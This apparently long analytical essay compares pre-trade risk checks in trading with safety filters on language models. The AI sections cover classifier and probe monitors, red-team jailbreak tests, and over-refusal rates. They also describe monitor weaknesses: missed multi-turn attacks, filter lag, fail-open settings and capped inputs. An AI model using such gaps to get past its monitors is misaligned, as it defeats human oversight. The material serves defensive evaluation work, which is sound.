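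The Chicago Fed wrote that removing pre-trade controls to reduce latency had sometimes caused trading errors, but its only example was MF Global. Trading firms' admissions in its later interviews are better evidence that speed led to fewer checks, but the firms didn't connect the missing checks to any major loss.

### Whether the penalties were large enough to matter

A penalty can make a slow check worth keeping by adding to the loss a firm expects without it. Knight's $12 million penalty added little, since it was less than 3 percent of the $460 million the firm had already lost. A firm that wasn't deterred by the risk of that loss would hardly be deterred by another $12 million.

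Penalties matter more when a firm gains from taking risks that mostly fall on others. The Wedbush case was of this kind, because the SEC acted over missing controls without waiting for a disaster. But $2.44 million was a small penalty for 18 months of unfiltered trading. If customers sent at least 2 billion shares a month, it came to less than a hundredth of a cent per share. A broker that earned more than that by offering looser access would still have profited, although legal costs and reputational damage would reduce the gain.

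Insurance can work in the opposite direction, because a firm that expects its insurers to pay has less reason to prevent a loss, unless they charge more for weak controls or refuse coverage. In 2022, a New York appeals court ruled that MF Global's insurers had to cover the wheat loss, according to the New York Appellate Digest. But MF Global couldn't have relied on a payment, since its insurers fought the claim for 13 years.

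### Failures that never reach the record

Regulators mostly investigate failures that cause visible harm, so the published cases aren't a fair sample of all weak checks. Dooley's trading in January 2008 shows how much that harm depends on luck. He traded far beyond his means, as he did a month later, but made about $37,000 before commissions and fees. Nobody outside the branch reviewed the incident, and the CFTC described it publicly only after the February loss. If wheat had opened lower on February 27, he might have closed his position at a profit, and MF Global might have kept believing that its limits worked.

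Firms that trade only their own money can also keep their failures private. The Chicago Fed's 2010 letter mentions a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realize it was bankrupt and call its bank. The letter doesn't name the firm, and its source is a remark by the head of the exchange Eurex at a 2007 industry conference.

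Some of the firms with the strongest reason to save microseconds belong to that group, and the Market Access Rule doesn't bind those that aren't brokers. The five cases in the table all involve brokers, and four of the firms were large businesses with many customers, so the cases probably understate how often the fastest trading firms cut back their checks.

Even when regulators investigate, they have little need to establish a motive. To penalize Knight, the SEC had to show that the firm's controls weren't reasonably designed. To penalize MF Global, the CFTC had to show that the firm's supervision was inadequate or that it hadn't supervised diligently. Neither test depends on whether a firm wanted to save time, save money or avoid annoying its traders.

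Most of these cases also ended in settlements, so the firms agreed to findings that were never tested at trial. MF Global's settlement barred it from publicly denying the CFTC's findings or suggesting that they lacked a factual basis, so after December 2009 the firm couldn't easily have claimed in public that the real reason was speed.

The regulators' silence about speed is weak evidence that speed was not a cause. Suppose speed caused half of all serious failures, but regulators mentioned it in only one in ten of those cases. The chance that five accounts in a row would leave it out is about 77 percent. If regulators always mentioned it, the chance would be only 3 percent. Nobody knows how often regulators mention speed when it is the cause, but given what they have to prove, the rate is probably much closer to one in ten than to 100 percent.

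This problem affects the technical findings less, because regulators have to describe what was wrong with a check even if they never ask why. The findings are good evidence that Merrill Lynch's limits were too high and that Knight failed to review its installation, and neither fault saved any meaningful time. But they can't show how many other firms removed a check for speed and were lucky enough never to need it.

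## What pre-trade checks cost in time and in market quality

Penalty cases rarely reveal whether a firm skipped a check to save time, but stock market data show what happened when brokers had to add one. From November 30, 2011, brokers had to compare customers' orders with credit and capital limits before the orders reached an exchange. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021), the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of these checks, found that firms that relied on speed then traded less and the traders they used to beat did better. We would expect both effects if the checks took a meaningful amount of time.

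### Trading before and after the credit checks

The study covers 120 US stocks, split equally between large, medium and small companies, over 80 trading days from October 2011 through January 2012. For each stock and day, the researchers estimated

outcome = the stock's usual level + trend over time + effect of the new checks + adjustments for price, volatility and turnover

The model sets the effect of the checks to zero before November 30 and to a constant afterwards. The estimate is right only if nothing else changed trading costs around that date, beyond what the trend and the adjustments capture. This is a strong assumption because the checks applied to every US stock at once, leaving no unaffected stocks for comparison.

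The outcomes include three measures of trading costs. Suppose a market maker sells shares at $20.01 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is $20.00. The effective spread is the one cent the buyer pays above the midpoint. If the midpoint rises to $20.04 a few seconds later, the price impact is four cents. The realized spread is the effective spread minus the price impact, so the market maker has lost three cents. Price impact is high when market makers often trade with someone faster or better informed.

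The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* gives the results as percentages of the share price:

| Measure | Average | Change after November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact after 1 second | 0.028 | −0.004 |
| Price impact after 5 seconds | 0.037 | −0.005 |
| Price impact after 15 seconds | 0.044 | −0.007 |
| Effective spread | 0.067 | −0.004 |
| Realized spread after 15 seconds | 0.023 | No significant change |

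Price impact fell by roughly 15 percent of its average, so market makers were losing less to faster traders. Competition seems to have forced them to pass on the benefit, because their margin didn't change while the effective spread fell by about 6 percent. On a $10,000 trade, that saved an investor about 40 cents, compared with an average cost of $6.71. A 2013 working paper on the same ban, quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), had estimated that effective spreads fell by 9.6 percent.

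The number of quotes also fell by about 24 percent, and the number of trades by about 15 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the checks delayed orders and forced out some strategies that depended on speed.

They tested this by timing how soon traders took a new best price after someone posted it. The share of trades that came 100 to 200 microseconds later fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. The share that took under 100 microseconds didn't change significantly. Market makers got slightly quicker at revising or canceling their Nasdaq quotes after a trade on another exchange. The share of these changes that came within three milliseconds rose by about 1.1 points.

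### How well the result holds up

Trading often changes around the end of the year, so the researchers repeated the comparison around November 30, 2012, when no new checks began. Price impact didn't fall significantly that time. When they allowed for the small change that did occur, the 2011 effect shrank from 0.004 to 0.002 at one second, but only from 0.007 to 0.006 at fifteen seconds.

They also matched the 80 small and medium-sized US companies with Canadian companies whose shares didn't trade in the United States. Canada's own rule didn't take effect until March 2013. Relative to the Canadian stocks, the number of US quotes fell by about 27 percent and trades by about 16 percent. US spreads also fell more than Canadian ones, but the Canadian data allowed only a rough estimate of spreads from each day's high and low prices. Canadian spreads narrowed somewhat too, so part of the US improvement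 probably had nothing to do with the checks.

The fall in volatility after November 30 is another possible explanation, because market makers usually charge less in a calm market. The main estimates adjust for each stock's volatility. Using the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US market, gave nearly the same results.

In contrast, price impact didn't fall after July 14, 2011, when brokers had to start checking individual orders for errors in size and price. A-Team Insight's *Not Much Ado About …*, a trade press post from that day, reported less fanfare than expected and took this as a sign that most firms had found a way to comply. Many brokers may already have been running these checks, or the checks may have been too quick to matter. A credit check is harder to do quickly because it needs a running total of everything the customer has sent. The difference between July and November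 therefore suggests the delay depends heavily on the type of check.

### Who paid for the delay

The SEC had expected the rule to reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, but the study found the opposite. The firms that lost speed also lost income, and some of their strategies stopped working, but much of that income had come indirectly from investors through wider spreads. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on trading, calls this cost a "latency arbitrage tax" on liquidity.

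The SEC expected the rule to cost brokers $112.9 million a year. A saving of 0.004 percent on $2.8 trillion of trades would match that cost, and investors trade far more US stock than that in a year. But part of the saving is money that fast traders would otherwise have kept, so it isn't all a net gain to society. The study also omits the value of trades that stopped happening, some of which may have benefited both sides.

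Other evidence suggests that society gets little from extra speed. *A Tale of Two Consequences* (2016) cites research that found many more canceled orders but no real increase in trading volume when trading speeds went from microseconds to nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

Slowing every message would not necessarily make trading cheaper. The 2011 delay seems to have mainly slowed firms that traded at outdated prices, which gave market makers more time to withdraw those prices. A check that slowed cancellations equally would leave the order of arrival unchanged, so it wouldn't harm competition but probably wouldn't produce the same saving.

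The study also doesn't measure how many accidents the checks prevented. Serious failures are too rare to appear reliably in four months of data, and stopping one doesn't change the average spread on an ordinary day. The study does weaken the objection that slower orders make trading more expensive for everyone else. If that objection is wrong, a check can be worth the delay to society even if it prevents few accidents, though the firm running it might still prefer to be faster.

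### From microseconds to nanoseconds

Brokers and vendors were already competing to make the checks faster when the rule took effect. In mid-2011, firms including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura claimed their checks added only two or three microseconds, according to A-Team Insight's *Delaying The Inevitable*. Fixnetix, a technology vendor, claimed its hardware could run more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds.

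These claims are hard to reconcile with the trading data, because a delay of three microseconds can't turn a 200-microsecond reaction into a 900-microsecond one. Many of the fastest traders may have left the market, which would raise the share of slower trades without slowing anyone, or typical checks may have been much slower than the advertised ones. A-Team Insight expected the big firms to build the fastest systems and smaller firms to rely on outside suppliers, whose checks would probably take a little longer.

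Fixnetix's approach spread. *Trading Technology Tunes Into Intricacies of Market Access Rule* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that by late 2012, trading platforms were adding field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) to run the checks. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one job. Software on an ordinary server typically copies an incoming order into memory and then runs its tests as a series of instructions, sometimes waiting while the processor does something else. On an FPGA, each test can have its own circuit close to the network connection. The circuits run at the same time, so twenty simple tests may take little longer than one. They can also start checking the beginning of an order before the rest has arrived.

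This works best when the chip needs only the order and a stored number. It can compare the order's size with a limit, for instance, or look up the stock on a restricted list. Checking a price band is almost as easy if the chip also receives current prices.

Most of the more recent figures also come from companies with something to sell. The table draws on NYSE Arca's Federal Register filing, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2023), on Hyannis Port Research's (HPR) *Comment Letter and Petition for Suspension and Disapproval* (2023), and on interviews in Global Trading's *The need for speed*. HPR sells pre-trade checks, and Magmio and Exegy sell technology to fast traders.

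| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE Arca, 2023 | All of the exchange's optional risk checks together | "Significantly less than one microsecond" |
| HPR, 2023 | A duplicate check that tracks each stock separately, without special hardware | Several microseconds |
| HPR, 2023 | Any check that tracks several sets of data, without special hardware | Tens of microseconds |
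| Magmio, 2025 | Trading decisions made on an FPGA | Tens of nanoseconds |
| Exegy, 2025 | The fastest trading firms | About 9 nanoseconds |

The last two rows give trading speeds, not check times, but they indicate how short a delay these firms might notice. In the London race data, a delay of 3.8 microseconds cost a leading firm about £2,650 a day. At that rate, a 100-nanosecond check would cost about £70 a day, so even a thinly capitalized firm would have little reason to remove it.

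That calculation uses winning margins from 2015. If they have since become 100 times narrower, a check that takes 100 nanoseconds now costs as much as a 10-microsecond check did then, or about £5,400 a day. In the earlier worked example, keeping the check saved a firm that could lose only £30 million £4,800 a day in expected losses, so at this cost the firm would drop the check. Faster checks reduce the temptation to drop them only if they speed up more quickly than the traders do.

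### Adding up exposure across exchanges

A chip beside one exchange has no immediate record of the orders a customer has just sent to another. To enforce a single credit limit, the broker must combine information from every exchange, and a faster chip doesn't shorten the time that information takes to travel. At about a millisecond per 100 miles, a message between two data centers 20 miles apart takes 200 microseconds, 2,000 times Fixnetix's claimed time for all its checks.

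The broker can avoid this delay by splitting the limit among the exchanges. It can also calculate the total separately, so that orders don't wait for the calculation, and send the result to the chip, which compares each order with the latest total it has received. Quod Financial's *Pre-Trade Risk Controls in Electronic Trading*, a vendor's product page, describes a similar division, with position limits in the order management system and "fast final validation" at the gateway to the exchange.

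A total calculated this way is always slightly out of date, so a customer can go over the limit before the chip reacts. The most it can exceed the limit by is roughly

orders per second × value of each order × age of the total in seconds

The SEC's hypothetical faulty algorithm sends $6 million of orders a second. If the running total of orders is one millisecond old, the customer can exceed a $1 million limit by about $6,000, which hardly matters. If the total is five minutes old, as at one of the brokers the Chicago Fed interviewed, the limit gives almost no protection. A broker can therefore get most of the protection of an exact total without making orders wait for it, as long as the total is recent and the chip can still reject orders. But a regulator might not accept the lag, because the rule requires the credit check to count orders as the customer enters them.

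### Checks that the exchange runs for everyone

A working group of the futures industry body FIA wanted some controls at exchanges to be compulsory for all trading, "to ensure a level playing field", as quoted in WatersTechnology's *Industry Calls for Exchange-Based Risk Management Tools*.

Citadel Securities and five exchange operators, including NYSE and Nasdaq, published a paper on operational risk (*Market Lens*, 2021). According to NYSE Arca's filing, the paper warned that if a check slows only the firms that choose to use it, all firms have a reason to avoid it. It recommended processing every order in the same way, whichever checks a firm has switched on. It compared this to a data center that gives every server the same length of cable to the matching engine, so that no firm gains from sitting closer.

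The exchange operator MEMX says it applies its checks consistently to all orders. MIAX Pearl says that 12 of its 14 risk checks cause no extra delay for the firms that use them. NYSE designed its optional checks in the same way in 2020, starting with limits on a firm's total credit and on the value and size of each order.

In December 2022, NYSE Arca proposed more checks, including price limits, a restricted list, a test for duplicate orders and a comparison of each order's size with the stock's normal trading volume. Firms could choose whether to set limits, but every order would pass through the checks. HPR objected, so NYSE Arca withdrew the proposal. It filed a revised version in February 2023, and three other NYSE exchanges made similar filings.

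### What HPR said about latency

In a March 2023 letter, HPR told the SEC that the need for minimal latency "competes directly with the quality of the risk controls". As an example, it said the exchanges had simplified their test for duplicate orders to keep it fast. The simplified test looks for a stream of buy or sell orders that exceeds a set limit within a set time. HPR says that if a faulty program repeatedly buys shares in two companies at once, such as Google and Microsoft, the test misses the problem and the orders continue.

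The test would need a separate count for each stock to catch both streams. HPR claims that keeping these counts takes several microseconds by ordinary methods, but that its own technology can do it quickly. NYSE Arca's filing doesn't describe how its duplicate test works, so we can't use it to check the criticism. HPR sells a competing product, and more than a billion shares a day pass through its systems, so it had an obvious reason to make the exchange's checks sound inferior. It also seems to have inferred the exchanges' motive instead of learning it from them.

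If HPR is right, an exchange could weaken even the checks it runs for everyone to keep its market fast. Those checks delay every firm on the exchange equally, but exchanges compete with each other for orders. NYSE Arca acknowledged in its filing that customers could "vote with their feet" if the extra delay weren't worth it.

HPR also accused the exchanges of contradicting themselves by saying the delay was important enough to impose on everyone, yet too small to affect HPR's customers. Both statements can be true, because a delay of half a microsecond can decide a race if it affects only one firm but changes little if it affects them all. But HPR's customers would still wait for two sets of checks, while a firm that relied only on the exchange would wait for one.

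HPR predicted that brokers would respond by relying on the exchange's checks alone. NYSE Arca replied that its checks don't add up exposure across markets and can't replace a broker's own risk management. But the risk was real, because the Chicago Fed had found more than a decade earlier that some trading firms and brokers relied solely on exchanges' checks. A free check that adds no relative delay might lead a broker to drop a more thorough one.

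HPR was less convincing when it dismissed Citadel's warning that firms would avoid controls. It pointed out that the Market Access Rule doesn't allow a broker to trade without controls. But the exchanges' checks were an optional extra layer that a broker could leave out and still comply with the rule.

HPR also argued that Rule 611, the best-price rule, prevents firms from avoiding a slow exchange. If the SEC repeals the rule, that argument will be much weaker, and exchanges could then compete more on latency.

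The dispute continued into April, when HPR wrote again and NYSE replied two days later, according to the SEC's *Comments on NYSE Chicago, Inc. Rulemaking* (2023). The exchanges kept their new controls. In June 2024, NYSE and NYSE Chicago added an order-rate limit that applies only to firms that choose to set it. They said several market participants had asked for it. The SEC waived NYSE's usual 30-day wait, partly because other exchanges already offered similar checks, according to the notices in the Federal Register (2024).

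### Orders sent before the decision

In European futures markets, some trading firms save time through speculative triggering, which means starting to send an order before deciding whether to place it. A firm's FPGA chip begins transmitting as soon as the first part of a market update arrives, then reads the rest. The chip completes the order if the update makes the trade worthwhile, and otherwise has to stop the message from becoming an order.

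Eurex, the German futures exchange, provides a network address for this purpose. Its equipment drops messages sent there before they reach the matching engine. Because the address comes early in the message, the firm must decide quickly whether to use it. Jonas Ullmann, Eurex's chief operating officer, told Global Trading that a participant can send at most 30,000 network messages a second and 600,000 a minute.

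Global Trading analyzed 2.3 billion orders for futures on the DAX, Germany's main stock index, over the six years from February 2019. It reports that the share modified within a millisecond rose from 11 percent in 2019 to more than 17 percent in 2024. At Euronext, the number of changes made within 100 microseconds almost tripled for one stock, BNP Paribas. These figures show that trading got faster, but they don't measure speculative triggering. They count changes to existing orders, and a message that Eurex drops never becomes an order, so it wouldn't appear in the data.

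In March 2025, the Paris market maker Mosaic Finance accused Eurex of letting fast traders flood it with millions of corrupted orders a second to get to the front of the queue. Eurex says it repeatedly investigated Mosaic's concerns and found no merit in them. Vincent Akkermans, who worked on trading software at the market maker Optiver until 2018, told Global Trading that developers knew they could corrupt a message at the last moment. He said they also knew this would break the rules, and they intended to send only valid messages. His account covers one firm several years before the complaint. Optiver declined to say whether it still uses the technique.

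None of these accounts shows a firm skipping a risk check. Mosaic's complaint, as reported, is about corrupted messages and unfair priority. Stephane Tyc, who runs the network provider McKay Brothers, says the firms in these markets have robust internal controls, but his company sells services to some of them.

Speculative triggering leaves very little time for a check. On a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, a 100-byte message takes 80 nanoseconds to send. A check that starts with the message and finishes within that time could still reject an order without adding any delay, but the firm would have to spoil the message if it had already sent the address. A slower check would have to run before the firm started sending, so the firm would lose its head start. An inspector would need to examine the design of the firm's chip to find out whether the firm had left out the check,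 because the exchange receives only the finished order.

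## What safety filters cost in language models

A slow check hurts a trading firm mainly by making it lose races to faster firms. A filter on a language model may make users wait longer for replies or require more computing power, and it will sometimes refuse harmless requests. Each of these problems can occur without the others. A filter can add a quarter to the computing bill without delaying anyone, and one that needs almost no computing can still annoy customers by refusing too many harmless requests.

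### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built two versions of their classifiers at Anthropic. Outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking the first, which refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had put robustness first and accepted that nobody could use such a system commercially.

The second version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded system blocked more than 95 percent of attempts to extract such information, compared with 14 percent for Sonnet alone. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough.

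The 23.7 percent is an increase in processing cost, not in response time. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from the cost of processing each token in a sample of real queries, assuming an efficient implementation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain why a filter can increase processing cost without causing a matching delay. A small classifier can process the prompt on separate chips while the main model does the same, and it will usually finish first. Checking the output without adding delay is harder, because a separate classifier can't start on a token until the main model has produced it.

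The refusal figure is an average, and a working chemist would be refused far more often. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, but only 1.5 percent of those in MMLU, a broader and easier exam. The rate of wrongful refusals also rose, to about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic, when the researchers applied the same methods to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

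### How a cheap first stage cuts the bill

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that these drawbacks had limited the system's use. They first replaced the input classifier with one that reads the reply together with its prompt, which required more computation, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation. The table compares their four systems. The third column shows how many serious weaknesses paid attackers found per million queries.

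| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings come mostly from running the expensive classifier on a small part of the traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of a two-stage system as

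total cost = cost of the first stage + share of traffic passed on × cost of the second stage

They also give illustrative figures for how much computing classifiers of different sizes add, as a percentage of the main model's. Running a large classifier on all traffic adds 25 percent, a medium one 9 percent and a probe 0.1 percent. If the medium classifier screens all traffic and passes a tenth of it to the large one, the total is 9 + 0.1 × 25, or 11.5 percent. The first stage accounts for most of that computing, as it did in Anthropic's own two-stage system, where its share was about 77 percent. Replacing the medium classifier with a probe that passes on 5.5 percent of traffic lowers the total to about 1.5 percent.

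The first stage can be oversensitive because flagging an exchange only sends it to the second stage. In Anthropic's final system, the first-stage probe flagged about 5.5 percent of traffic and the system refused 0.05 percent, so roughly one in 110 flagged exchanges ended in a refusal. The second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system averages its score with the probe's, giving them nearly equal weight, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

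The two-stage system of language models cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but a newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline would have cut it by a factor of three anyway. The two-stage design itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8. Switching to a probe then cut compute by another factor of eight.

The final system's 3.5 percent is relative to the earlier classifiers' cost, not the main model's. If those classifiers added about 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, the new system adds a little under 1 percent. This conversion is rough because Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the models they guarded between the two measurements.

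In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the earlier type of system to 0.050 percent for their probe version. They contrast the new rate with the 0.38 percent from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost 90 percent. The probe version also refused about one more request in 7,000 than the two-stage version without a probe (0.050 percent against 0.036 percent), so some of the reduction in computing may have meant refusing more requests. All these rates include justified refusals, so they are upper limits on the rate of wrong ones.

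The robustness figures need similar care, because attackers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. Still, nothing in the table suggests that Anthropic achieved its savings by weakening protection.

A cascade has two drawbacks that don't appear in the computing bill. Exchanges that the first stage passes as harmless never reach the better classifier, and the few that go to the second stage take longer. The delay matters less to a company that wants a fast typical reply than to one that promises every reply within a fixed time.

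### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with full language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting a language model to classify requests. The test sets included ordinary coding requests, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, and real attack requests, some spread over several turns of conversation.

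| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe did as well as the language model on short attacks and better on security questions. It did worse on conversations that turned harmful gradually and on ordinary traffic, where its false alarm rate was 0.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the language model. On a million ordinary requests, that difference would mean 4,000 extra false alarms. The simplest probe tested, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, had a weighted error of 6.18 percent. Probe design therefore mattered more than the choice between a probe and a language model, and the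 better probes needed almost no extra computation.

Combining the two gave the best value. A cascade that sent only uncertain prompts to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate, but the cost difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The weights in the last row reflect a company's priorities for such a filter, with an error rate on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this weighting because almost all real requests are harmless.

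### A probe that beats larger models

A probe can catch more misuse than a large language model used as a filter. Alfano and colleagues, at the AI company Reflection AI, trained a probe with about 350,000 adjustable parameters to detect cyber misuse of Beam, a model with 501 billion. They tested it on 6,282 recorded sessions in which an AI agent carried out tasks, and divided each session into chunks, such as a request or an action. The probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, the language model they compared it with, caught 72.7 percent. The researchers had set both to flag no more than 5 percent of harmless sessions in a separate set of data.

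Much of this advantage disappears in judging whether a whole session contained anything harmful. The probe caught 94.1 percent of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6 percent. The probe was better at finding where the harm occurred, which matters for a filter that must stop a reply partway. The probe had also been trained on more than a million labeled chunks, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model following written instructions. The result shows that a specialized probe can beat a general-purpose model and cost far less to run, but it is weaker evidence of how a probe would compare with an equally specialized language model.

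The probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 percent, or about one session. But the probe had many more chances to raise a false alarm, because it checked every token while Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole.

Alfano and colleagues also measured how their probe affected a working server, which few of these studies do. They ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 chips with up to 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users and the probe sharing one of the four chips, the server produced 4.8 percent less text, and the median time to first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Even a probe that needs negligible arithmetic can therefore cause a noticeable delay, because tokens have to wait for their scores.

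Giving the probe a fifth chip of its own reduced the loss of output to 0.6 percent, the figure in the paper's summary. That figure does not account for the added chip. Five chips were doing slightly less work than four had done without the probe, so output per chip fell by about 20 percent. An operator could recover some of that lost output per chip if the extra chip could score text for several servers at once.

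### Guard models that read every token

A company without access to a model's activations can't use a probe, but it can run a separate guard model that checks the text as it appears. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team. One classifies a reply after the main model has finished it. The other receives the prompt at the same time as the main model, then each token of the reply as the main model generates it. It labels every token safe, unsafe or controversial, and the operator's software determines whether to interrupt the reply.

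The streaming form has to judge unfinished sentences, which should make it less accurate. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 83.6 out of 100 on six public test sets for a 4-billion-parameter version of the form that waits for the whole reply. F1 combines the share of harmful replies that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Scores ranged from 69.8 to 92.7 across the sets, so a difference of a point or two between filters means little unless they were tested on the same sets.

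*Kelp* (2025) compares both forms of Qwen3Guard with a new streaming filter, Kelp, which reads the main model's internal state. On public data, Kelp beat the streaming Qwen3Guard in most cases and came close to the larger form, which sees the whole reply. This suggests that streaming filters can recover much of the accuracy lost to streaming, though the comparison comes from Kelp's developers.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks the reply at the end of each sentence. This needs far fewer calls than checking every token and lets the guard evaluate a complete thought. Each call takes about 36 milliseconds.

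### What a few milliseconds measure

Papers on safety filters measure different kinds of delay. *ADTGuard* (2026) measures the time to the first token and to the end of the reply, with and without its filter. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) times a single call to a guard model that answers only "allow" or "block". Lenin and colleagues time one step of HaloGuard 2.0, in which the guard reads one more token of each reply it is monitoring.

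| Filter | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues' probe, 64 users, shared chip | Median time to first token | 288 ms without, 385 ms with |
| *ADTGuard*, 1,000-token prompt | Time to first token | 104 ms without, 127 ms with |
| *ADTGuard*, 1,024-token reply | Time to the end of the reply | 19.3 s without, 21.7 s with |
| *Persona Guardrail* | One guard call | Median 19–25 ms; nine in ten finish within 57–61 ms |
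| *SentGuard* | One guard call | 36 ms |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 64 replies at once | One step | 23.7 ms |

*ADTGuard* adds 22 to 25 milliseconds to the wait for the first token, whatever the length of the prompt. That nearly doubles the wait for a 128-token prompt, from 25 to 46 milliseconds, but adds only 13 percent for a 2,048-token prompt. The percentage depends mostly on the length of the prompt, and few people would notice an extra 25 milliseconds in either case.

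The filter also adds about 2.3 milliseconds to every later token, or 2.4 seconds over the long reply in the table. Someone reading the text as it streams would hardly notice, because the model still produces about 48 tokens a second, much faster than most people read. A program that needs the complete reply before its next step would wait the full 2.4 extra seconds at each step.

HaloGuard takes 23.7 milliseconds to check one token from each of 64 replies at once. Lenin and colleagues divide that time by 64 to get 0.37 milliseconds per token. This is a fair measure of the computing each token requires, because one chip can check about 2,700 tokens a second. But each reply still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its next score, so the guard can check any single reply at only about 42 tokens a second. Lenin and colleagues note that the guard adds delay only if its step takes longer than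 the main model's. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 10 milliseconds per token, so the guard would fall behind. The operator would then have to slow the reply to the guard's pace, let unchecked text through, or have the guard read several tokens at a time.

Most of these figures leave out part of the delay users experience. *Persona Guardrail*'s times exclude the network and the rest of the application, so a company that calls a guard in another data center would wait longer. Requests can also queue when a service is busy, and the slowest replies may bother users more than the median. The figures can also overstate the delay, because a guard that checks the prompt in parallel with the main model may add nothing to the wait.

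*Persona Guardrail* also shows how a time limit can shape a check. Its developers wanted the guard to take only a small fraction of the application's total running time, so they set a target of less than 100 milliseconds for nine in ten calls. They met it partly through better engineering, such as reusing work on instructions that every call shares. They also capped the guard's input at 4,096 tokens, which saves time but may leave out context the guard needs in a long conversation. Hyannis Port Research accused US stock exchanges of a similar compromise, saying they had simplified their test for duplicate orders to keep it fast.

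### What happens when models get faster

A filter's effect also depends on how fast the main model writes. The numbers in this example are assumed, and the reply is 500 tokens long.

| | Model writes 100 tokens a second | Model writes 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write the reply | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Increase from a blocking input check of 150 ms | 3% | 30% |
| Text shown before a parallel filter reacts, if its verdict lags by 300 ms | 30 tokens | 300 tokens |
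| Share of the reply | 6% | 60% |

The blocking check takes 150 milliseconds in both cases, and its share of the total grows only because everything else has become faster. In the faster system, the check is one of the largest remaining delays, so engineers trying to reduce response time further could face more pressure to shorten it, even if users don't care whether the whole reply takes 0.65 seconds or 0.5.

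With a parallel filter, a faster model shows the user more harmful text before the filter reacts. The number of tokens exposed is the filter's lag divided by the model's time per token, a ratio that *Predict, Don't React* also uses. At 1,000 tokens a second and a lag of 300 milliseconds, a harmful passage of 300 tokens could be complete on the user's screen before the filter reacts. To keep exposure to 30 tokens, the filter would have to return its result in 30 milliseconds. Otherwise the operator would have to hold text back, which would make the filter a blocking one.

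A filter that checks each sentence would also be too slow for a fast enough model. Suppose sentences are 20 tokens long and the guard takes SentGuard's 36 milliseconds to check each one. At 100 tokens a second, the model takes 200 milliseconds to write a sentence, so the guard can check one long before the next is complete. At 1,000 tokens a second, a new sentence arrives every 20 milliseconds, faster than the guard can check them. The model would write a 500-token reply in half a second, but the guard would need 0.9 seconds to check its 25 sentences one at a time.

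Filters may speed up too, since guard models run on the same kinds of chips as the models they screen and benefit from many of the same improvements. A probe keeps up more easily because it uses activations the main model has already computed. As with pre-trade checks on faster trading hardware, a check's gain in speed matters relative to that of the system around it.

### Why an operator might still leave out a cheap filter

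A company has little reason to remove a probe for cost or speed if it adds only 1 percent to the computing bill and a few milliseconds to the reply, but the probe can still fail to run. Khatri's library has an option to fail open when a probe exceeds its time limit, and a circuit breaker that stops calling a component after repeated failures. With both set to favor speed, the server would be most likely to skip the filter when it is busiest. A benchmark's average delay wouldn't show how often that happens.

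A filter that takes little compute to run can still take a lot of work to build. Alfano and colleagues' probe works only with Beam and only for one policy on cyber misuse. Another model would need its own probe, trained and tested for it, and a company in a hurry could launch the model before the probe was ready. The filter would then be missing because of competition to release new models, rather than competition to answer quickly.

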